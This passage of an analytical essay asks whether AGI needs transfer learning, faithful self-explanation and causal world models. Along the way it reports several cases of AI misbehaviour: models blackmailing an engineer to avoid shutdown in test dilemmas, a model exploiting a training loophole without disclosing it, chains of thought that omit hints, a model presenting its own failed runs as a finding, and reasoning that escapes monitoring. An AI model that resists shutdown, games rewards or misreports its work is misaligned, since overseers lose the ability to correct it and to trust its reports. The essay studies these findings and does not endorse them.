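| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 |

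Part of the rise may come from a change in scoring. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level was originally the second-best human performance, which rewarded lucky runs, and now reflects more typical play. But an easier baseline barely raises the score of a model that can hardly finish a level, and GPT-6 Astra did not need one. It used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

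Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented an algebraic shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. That looks like transfer from programming and mathematics to games without code or equations, although the notes alone aren't enough to establish where the habit came from.

People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed, or at most about $18 a game. Astra's best run would have cost about $139 a game if it had covered all 135 games, but it covered only one part of the set, so the actual cost per game was higher.

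ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Work without an answer key

Office work is messier than a game, and current models do worse at it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards they would apply to an employee, so a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

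Models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra could almost certainly have explained the effect of such a limit if asked, but it did not apply that knowledge when nothing in the task prompted it to, which is also a failure of transfer.

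*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round of tests in November, which again covered six models. None met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch's own work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

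If skill at benchmarks carried over evenly to other work, two models with the same index score should have done about equally well. Fable 5.2 may have done better because it gets more out of the same skills, or because its developers trained it on more work of this kind. We can't tell which from Epoch's scores, but either way the index poorly predicted performance on the unfamiliar job. Models are uneven even where computers can check the answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software.

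Other tests of long or open-ended work give similar results. The AA-Briefcase benchmark simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat threads and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model met every criterion on only 3 per cent of tasks. The evaluation group METR is known for a plot in which the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's evidence and includes tasks that depend on judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

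In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first trials of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, replies that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) collects cases of rapid improvement in work that is hard to check. On one benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 could complete about 16 per cent by November. On another, models grade arguments in philosophy and decision theory, and Todd projects that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. He grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning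 and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

Results on freelance work also support his view. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index of real paid projects, from architecture to animation, in which human judges compare each AI result with a professional's. The best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent.

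Both sides could be right about the scores. If a model goes from 40 to 95 per cent on checkable tasks and from 2 to 16 per cent on open-ended ones, it has improved at both while the gap between them has grown. The two sides disagree mainly about the next few years, and rising scores don't settle that because they can come from either transfer or direct practice. Todd argues that skills spread from checkable work to the rest, which would be transfer. He also argues that the standard training methods work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer, which would be direct practice. If practice accounts for most of the gains, each new kind of work will need its own training, and Todd's trend lines will be of little use for predicting how well models will do jobs they haven't been trained for.

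### The over-trained student

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the weakness is fundamental. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that a model could pass very hard tests and yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

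Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because that student needed so little practice. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more.

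He also suspects that developers, if only inadvertently, choose training tasks with the published tests in mind because they want good scores on release day. That would explain part of the difference between test results and usefulness. It is also a reason to be cautious about ARC-AGI-3, since anyone can now train a model on similar games. The scored games were not public, so a model trained that way would still have to transfer what it learned, but only from one small puzzle game to another.

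An experiment at Anthropic is relevant to the two students, although it concerned conduct rather than skill. Anthropic had found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models not to do this. One set of training data closely imitated the test dilemmas. In another, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, so the model itself was never under threat.

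According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of imitation data. The imitation data also did not improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. Training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, or to 3 per cent when the responses included the ethical deliberation behind them.

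In a passage that skybrian reproduces in *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas the earlier Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. A perfect score on a test that its developers know well is the kind of evidence Sutskever distrusts. The audits are stronger evidence because the training data did not imitate them.

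Poor generalisation therefore seems to depend partly on what developers train a model on, and is not simply a fixed property of neural networks. Earlier training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training, but the models ended up with different values because they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave. None of this refutes Sutskever, because a learner that needs carefully chosen lessons before anything transfers is still weaker than one that doesn't.

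### Counting evolution and childhood

How models compare with people depends on what counts as a person's training. Sutskever pointed out that by the age of 15, a person has taken in a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining. A 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply", and doesn't make the mistakes that models do.

A common reply is that this comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the human brain over some three billion years, and childhood, which adds years of learning. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and a model that picks up a task from three examples should be compared with an adult who does the same.

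When Patel put the two comparisons to him, Sutskever partly agreed, saying that evolution probably did equip people well for seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours largely because their vision is already excellent, and Sutskever thought his own had been good enough for driving when he was five. But people also learn programming and algebra well, which evolution can't have prepared them for, so he concluded that people may "have just better machine learning, period". He suggested that one ingredient is a reliable inner sense of how well one is doing, which lets a learner driver correct a mistake without waiting for a teacher's feedback.

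The size of the genome supports him on this point. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have passed down anything like the contents of a pretraining dataset. It could have passed down a very good method of learning, but then evolution's counterpart in AI is the decades researchers have spent looking for learning methods, rather than the data used to train one model.

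Since Sutskever spoke, GPT-6 Astra has outdone people on one measure in ARC-AGI-3: once trained, it needed less experience with a new game than a typical successful human player did. People still learn from far less data when all earlier learning is included, but someone choosing between a person and a model for a task may care only about how much experience each needs with that task. Sutskever's complaint about reliability applies either way, because a model can learn a game quickly and still misinterpret its own experiment.

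### Learning that lasts

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so what the model learns in a conversation about a company's filing system or a client's preferences is lost afterwards unless something outside the model stores it. This is a gap in continual learning rather than in transfer. A doctor who could no longer form new memories could still use thirty years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar patient, which is transfer, but wouldn't remember that patient the next day.

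ARC Prize tested Astra in two ways that show how much memory matters, even over a single game. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it kept its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and software condensed the record when it grew long. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5 per cent with notes alone and 98 per cent with its reasoning preserved. Because the model and the games were the same, most of its apparent failure to learn came from losing what it had learned.

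Developers can also build memory around a model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system from July 2026 that keeps one growing conversation for each game. It can also have a program written to simulate the game's rules, then test the program and plan with it. Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public games for $2,986. These written records are easy to inspect and don't overwrite old skills. But reading about a skill is not the same as having practised it, and the records must either fit into what the model can read at one time or be stored where the model can find the relevant part when needed.

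The alternative is to change the weights without causing the catastrophic forgetting that elastic weight consolidation was meant to prevent. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, from October 2025, Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which it uses for any piece of text. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent with this method, compared with 89 per cent after ordinary training, and it learned the new facts equally well. However, the test involved isolated facts, whereas a job also involves habits, exceptions and judgment.

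Sutskever considers continual learning central. He told Patel that by the usual idea of AGI "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning on the job. He would aim for something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can become a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that if copies of one model learned different jobs and pooled what they learned, which people cannot do by merging their memories, the result could soon exceed any person, even if the learning method never improved.

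### Whether transfer is solved

How well a system transfers what it learns depends on both the original task and the new one. Astra's skills carried over almost perfectly to small games with fixed rules, but much less well to running an experiment. Calling transfer "partly solved" is accurate but tells a reader little, because it leaves out which tasks the skills carry over to.

A more useful measure would be how much practice and correction a system needs on a new job before an employer would accept its work, compared with a competent newcomer, and how much of that it needs again a month later. A system would pass or fail separately on each kind of work. Epoch came close to using the first half of this measure when it dropped one task from its study. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so the staff now partly automate that step.

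Anyone who says that AGI needs better transfer first should therefore specify which kind is missing. The best-supported candidate is transfer from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that require judgment. Models also lose what they learn during use, and better transfer would not fix this, although people often attribute it to poor transfer.

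## Whether a general intelligence must be able to explain itself

The argument for requiring transfer learning is about performance, since a system that could not apply what it had learned to new tasks would fail at many of them. Requiring self-explanation needs a different argument, because a machine might give the right answer without being able to explain it. Świechowski argues that AGI is defined by comparison with people, who can justify their decisions, so an AGI should be able to do so too.

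This argument works only if people have the ability in question and that ability counts in the comparison.

### Which human abilities count

The popular tests for AGI that Świechowski lists suggest that researchers compare machines with people by what they can get done, not by whether they sleep, get bored or forget names. A machine passes the Turing test by holding a believable conversation, and the robot college student test by earning a degree. It passes the employment test by doing a job as effectively as the people who normally do it, and the coffee test by making a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house.

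The coffee test requires no explanation, but the other three tests probably require some. A judge in the Turing test might ask the machine why it dislikes opera, examiners give marks for working, and an employer may want to know why a project went over budget. The judge's question needs a believable answer and the exam needs correct working, but none of the tests checks whether an explanation describes what went on inside the machine.

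Explaining is one cognitive task among many, like translating or planning. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, a system could in principle be poor at explaining and still qualify. In practice it could not be very poor, because teaching, law, medicine and science all involve giving reasons.

### How well people explain their own choices

Świechowski accepts that people sometimes cannot justify what they did, but he thinks this is rare. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't know what caused their choices, and seldom notice this because a plausible explanation comes to mind anyway.

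In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it.

Another study suggests where such answers come from. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. The other students were shown the description afterwards and predicted almost the same effect. Those who had read it in the story apparently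 knew no more about its effect than those who were guessing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by picking a cause that seems plausible. These explanations are often right, because the real cause of a choice is often obvious.

They also drew on an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported using the hint, even under persistent questioning. Participants who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all said that it had helped them and that the real hint had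 not.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing groups, so it can't show which shoppers would have chosen the same stockings in any position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the rejected face, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent.

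Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some reasons could not have been true, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman was shown a dark-haired one and said they liked her dark hair. Others fitted the original choice, as when a participant shown a solemn woman praised her smile. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the experiment with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

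These results have limits. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they admit their own predictions of what would sway participants were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy article, argues that the stocking study does not show that introspection is untrustworthy, because sceptics have misidentified what introspection was supposed to reveal there. Judging a face in a laboratory also differs from choosing a mortgage after weeks of comparing offers, when a person can probably say a good deal about why they chose as they did.

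A definition of AGI cannot reasonably require a system to always report the causes of its decisions accurately, because people can't always do this, and they are the only undisputed example of general intelligence.

### Good reasons and true accounts

Świechowski's word "justify" covers both giving reasons that other people can check and reporting the process that led to the decision. The mathematician Henri Poincaré could once do the first but not the second. In a recollection that Nisbett and Wilson quote, he was stepping onto an omnibus when he realised that two sets of transformations he had been studying were identical. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea, so he could not say how he had found it, but other mathematicians needed only a proof to check it.

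In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI results on long-standing open problems, with the proofs in one document and "reasoning walkthroughs" in another. An expert can check a proof line by line without reading the walkthrough, and the theorem would still be true if the walkthrough misdescribed how the model had found the proof.

In other work, a good reason can conceal a flawed decision process. A manager who turns down a job applicant for lack of experience may be giving a true and relevant reason, even if the applicant's foreign surname tipped the decision. Checking the applicant's CV would confirm the reason but not reveal the discrimination. Detecting it would take a comparison, such as sending the same CV under a different name.

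Weld and Bansal (2018) use this kind of comparison to define intelligibility in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input would change its output. By that standard, an explanation of the manager's decision that left out the surname would fail, because it would lead people to predict that changing the name would make no difference.

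### What models leave out

Researchers can make the same comparison with language models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that models such as GPT-5 Thinking write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks more promising than the stocking shoppers' explanations because the model produces it while working on the problem. Nisbett and Wilson tested only what people said afterwards, and left open whether people might do better if interrupted during a mental process or coached to attend to it.

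Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint, much as Maier did. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches where it does.

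Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), allowing for switches that would have happened by chance. They used six kinds of hint, some innocent and some suspect, such as an answer that the model appeared to have obtained without permission. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Fewer than a third of Maier's participants reported his hint, so the models reported theirs about as often as people did, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

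The Anthropic researchers also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that let it score highly without solving the problem. The model learned to exploit the loophole more than 99 per cent of the time. In five of the six sets of tasks, its chain of thought mentioned the loophole in less than 2 per cent of cases.

A model can leave out a hint without trying to deceive anyone. Someone who glances at a clock and says it is noon doesn't usually mention the clock, and a model that can copy an answer has no need to write where it came from. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* supports this interpretation. In his earlier experiments, eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required real calculation, however, they had to write the calculation out, which made the hint's influence visible.

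This suggests that a chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. It may also explain why studies of chain-of-thought length seem to conflict. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought usually reveal more about what a model is doing, and that those of leading models are generally, but not perfectly, informative. In Anthropic's hint experiments, by contrast, unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. A model often needs long reasoning to solve a hard problem, but when it has already taken its answer from a hint, a long argument for that answer may play no part in reaching it.

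### How a model adds 36 and 59

A hint test can show that a model's explanation left something out, but researchers have to look inside the model to show that it described a process it had not used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing how parts of a network influence one another. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95 without writing out any steps.

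Inside the model, they found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, and established that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give the answer. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten neighbouring numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums when it learned to predict text. It had no training that would have made its explanations match its method.

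The addition method taught in school is a good reason to believe that 36 and 59 make 95, and anyone can check it, but it is false as a report of what the model did. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of human errors fits this case well because the model gave the account that a reasonable observer would have guessed.

Models can thus give correct answers while wrongly describing how they reached them. A critic might reply that simple sums are a poor test, because people also answer them too quickly to notice how they did it. For longer problems, models used to depend on writing down their steps, which gave people a better chance of following the real process.

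### Hard problems without visible steps

That dependence is weakening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a test of how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. The institute measured difficulty by how long a strong competitor in school mathematics contests would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes.

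A separate estimate, based on a wider range of tasks, is fairly close. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the length of task that Astra can complete half the time without a chain of thought is probably between 15 and 40 minutes of human work. The researchers say the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solves nearly all their test tasks. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

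Until recently, there was some reason to expect that more capable models would explain more. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to models writing out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, the length of the tasks models could complete doubled about once a year, roughly half as fast as an earlier study found for software tasks with it. The researchers note that their tests include some factual recall questions, so part of the growth may reflect better memory.

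Some of what makes models more capable also makes written reasoning steps less necessary. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model is better at predicting text, and that certain changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between better text prediction and reasoning without a chain of thought. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times. Each pass adds a step of computation that produces no text.

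A model that solves a problem silently can still write a solution afterwards, just as Poincaré could write a proof. The solution may be correct and easy to check. But like the explanation for 36 and 59, it comes after the fact, so readers have less reason to assume that it describes how the model got there.

### If ability grows and self-knowledge does not

If this continues, a model could eventually match people across most cognitive tasks while its accounts of its own reasoning remain as unreliable as they are now. Anyone who refused to call it an AGI for that reason would have to explain why machines must meet a standard that people do not meet. Qureshi and colleagues ask for explainability that "mirrors human cognition", but evidence from psychology suggests that people also invent plausible reasons for what they do, so a model that did the same would fit that description.

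There is a much stronger case for including the ability to give checkable reasons in the definition. A machine that delivered correct legal judgments without reasons could not do a judge's job, because the reasons are part of the judgment and the losing side needs them to appeal. Current models already give checkable reasons in mathematics. In work that depends on judgment, they often give bad ones, as Astra did when it presented the failed runs in its own experiment as a discovery. Developers will have to fix such errors to reach AGI, but this is part of improving the models' work and does not require the models to report their inner workings faithfully.

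Faithful self-explanation might still be an engineering requirement. A system that misjudges why it succeeded will learn the wrong lesson, just as a participant who credited Maier's useless hint might look for twirling weights next time. This is a serious argument for some form of accurate self-monitoring, but it doesn't show that the system must be able to put the result into words. AlphaZero learned from its wins and losses without describing its reasons for any move. The recent jump in what models can solve without writing out steps also counts against the claim that progress depends on their explaining themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for the model that least needs written steps. None of this proves that developers can reach AGI without faithful self-explanation, but they have made a lot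 of progress without it.

The safety requirement is harder to dismiss. Weld and Bansal point out that a system can score perfectly on a flawed measure, and that understanding its decisions helps people check whether it is right for the right reasons. They also cite evidence that people think a claim more likely to be true simply because it comes with an explanation. An explanation that misrepresents how the system reached its decision could therefore be worse than none, since it would make users more confident without giving them better grounds. There is also a case for holding machines to a higher standard of explanation than people, because a widely used model could repeat the same hidden error in millions of decisions, while a prejudiced manager affects one office.

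Whether developers could meet that standard depends partly on what they train for. Earlier researchers had found that chains of thought sometimes become more faithful as a by-product of training on problems with checkable answers. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that this depends strongly on the training data, especially on how varied it is. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained for this directly by rewarding models for reasoning that helps predict their own output. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, and the reasoning improved in all three. The method does not guarantee faithfulness, because a chain of thought can predict an answer without having produced it. But it lets developers work on self-explanation separately from capability, whether or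 not a more capable model would need it.

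## Whether general intelligence needs causal models of the world

"Explanation" can also mean a system's understanding of why things happen, whether or not it can put that understanding into words. DARPA's "explanatory models" were explanations of this kind. The case for requiring an AGI to have them is stronger than the case for requiring it to explain itself, because they affect performance. A system that is wrong about causes will choose badly when circumstances change.

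### Seeing, intervening and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Seeing covers which things occur together, such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often than those who don't. Intervening covers the effects of an action, such as what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone. Imagining otherwise covers what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

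Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same illness, half of them mild cases and half severe. Its doctors give a treatment mainly to those who seem to need it, so they treat 20 of the 100 mild patients and 80 of the 100 severe ones. The treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups, from 80 to 90 per cent in mild cases and from 40 to 50 per cent in severe ones.

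Yet the treatment looks harmful in the hospital's overall figures. Of the 100 treated patients, 58 recover (18 mild cases and 40 severe). Of the 100 untreated patients, 72 recover (64 mild and 8 severe). A program that learned only this pattern would correctly predict that treated patients at this hospital do worse, but anyone who relied on it to decide whom to treat would withhold a treatment that works.

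Pearl writes $do(\text{treat})$ for the act of treating everyone, to distinguish it from observing who got treatment:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treat})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

Both lines use the same recovery rates. The upper one weights them by the mix of patients whom the doctors chose to treat, and the lower one by the mix of all patients. Treating no one would give 60 per cent. (The calculation assumes that nothing except severity affects both the doctors' choice and the patient's recovery.)

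Other hospitals might have the same kinds of patients but different habits.

| Patients whom doctors treat | Recovery among the treated | Recovery among the untreated | Recovery if doctors treat everyone | Recovery if doctors treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of mild, 80% of severe | 58% | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% of mild, 50% of severe | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 80% of mild, 20% of severe | 82% | 48% | 70% | 60% |

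The correlation goes from 14 points against the treatment to 34 points in its favour, although the treatment works equally well everywhere. A causal model transfers between these hospitals because it represents the doctors' habits separately from the treatment's effect. It can also predict recovery rates for a new mix of patients. If nine in ten were severe cases, it would predict 54 per cent recovery with treatment and 44 per cent without. It would fail at a hospital where the treatment itself worked differently, but only the part of the model describing the treatment's effect would need relearning.

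Even with this model, doctors cannot tell what would have happened to an individual patient under a different treatment decision. Out of every 100 severe patients, 50 recover if treated and 40 if untreated, but nobody can observe the same patient both ways. If the treatment never prevents a recovery, a severe patient who recovered after treatment had an 80 per cent chance of recovering without it. If it cures some patients but prevents others from recovering, that chance could be as low as zero. To narrow the range, doctors would need to know more about how the treatment works in the body.

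The hospital's records also fit another causal story. Suppose the doctors had tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, and had written down "mild" or "severe" a day after treatment. The same numbers would then mean that the treatment makes many patients worse, so the doctors should treat no one. More records of the same kind would not help a learner choose between the stories. It would need an experiment or outside knowledge, such as the order of events.

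### Learning by building models

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman argued that people learn largely by building causal models, which they use to explain, plan and imagine, and that the neural networks of the time mostly recognised patterns.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses Frostbite as an example, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network practised for about 924 hours and still did far worse than a professional player who had practised for two. A person who understands what the floes and the igloo do can also take on a new goal immediately, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. The network had learned which moves earned points, so it would have needed retraining for a new goal.

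The human player also had years of experience with jumping, cold water and other games, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from causal models. More recently, GPT-6 Astra outdid people in ARC-AGI-3 while keeping notes that amount to a small causal model of each game. This supports the view that fast learners build such models, but it also suggests that a general-purpose network can learn to build them, which weakens another part of the argument.

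### Adapting to a changed world

A critic could object that a network might learn habits that work in every hospital without learning what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) investigated whether such a shortcut is possible. Pearl had argued in 2018 that human-level AI was impossible without causal reasoning, but systems such as GPT-3 had since adapted to many tasks without explicit causal reasoning.

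They consider an agent that makes one decision, such as classifying a patient as high or low risk, in a world where some variables cause others. Someone then changes the world by fixing or shifting one or more variables, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must decide without further practice. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible average.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has no regret after any such change, or any random mixture of changes, one can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the outcome from the agent's decisions. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after these changes. The results hold for almost all worlds in which the best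 decision depends on how the world works, and the exceptions occur only when the numbers are finely balanced.

A simple case shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose someone loses 3 points for carrying an umbrella and 10 for getting wet, so they should carry one when the chance of rain is above 30 per cent. An experimenter announces that a machine will force rain on a random share of days. If the person starts carrying the umbrella once that share passes 12.5 per cent, they must be acting on a natural chance of rain of 20 per cent, since 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3. The experimenter can then interfere with the clouds, and then with whatever produces them, to see which changes affect the person's choice. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives a similar intuition for the theorem, tracing causes back from the outcome one layer at a time.

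The theorem requires an agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which no person can do, so an AGI that only matched people would need only partial causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem also covers only interventions, so it doesn't show that an AGI must be able to imagine how a past case would have gone if something had been different. The original version excluded decisions that change the world, such as giving a patient a drug, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the theorem to them.

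Needing a causal model also doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. If the data fit two causal explanations equally well, as the hospital records did, an agent cannot tell which will hold elsewhere. Richens and Everitt conclude that transfer learning contains "a hidden causal discovery problem". So if an AGI must transfer what it knows to a wide range of changed conditions, it must have learned a good deal about causes.

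### New goals in the same world

An AGI would also have to pursue new goals when its surroundings stay the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for this case. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. The agent can reach every state from every other, the probabilities of moving between states under each action never change, and the agent always has at least two actions to choose from.

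The agent must achieve goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence, including either-or goals. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate, $\delta$, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. A $\delta$ of 0.1 means that for every goal, its chance of success is at least 90 per cent of the best achievable chance.

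A world model here means an estimate, $\hat{P}$, of the true probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another. The theorem shows that an observer can derive such an estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a kitchen robot's pancake flip succeeds half the time, so $P = 0.5$, and the robot's failure rate is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals of 11 steps, the observer's estimate of $P$ could be off by as much as 0.24. If it can handle goals of 1,001 steps, the error is at most 0.024. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models.

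The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice between incompatible goals. For instance, the robot could press a green button and then land more than $k$ of 100 identical flips, or press a red button and then land $k$ or fewer. The value of $k$ at which it switches buttons shows roughly how many successful landings its behaviour is suited to.

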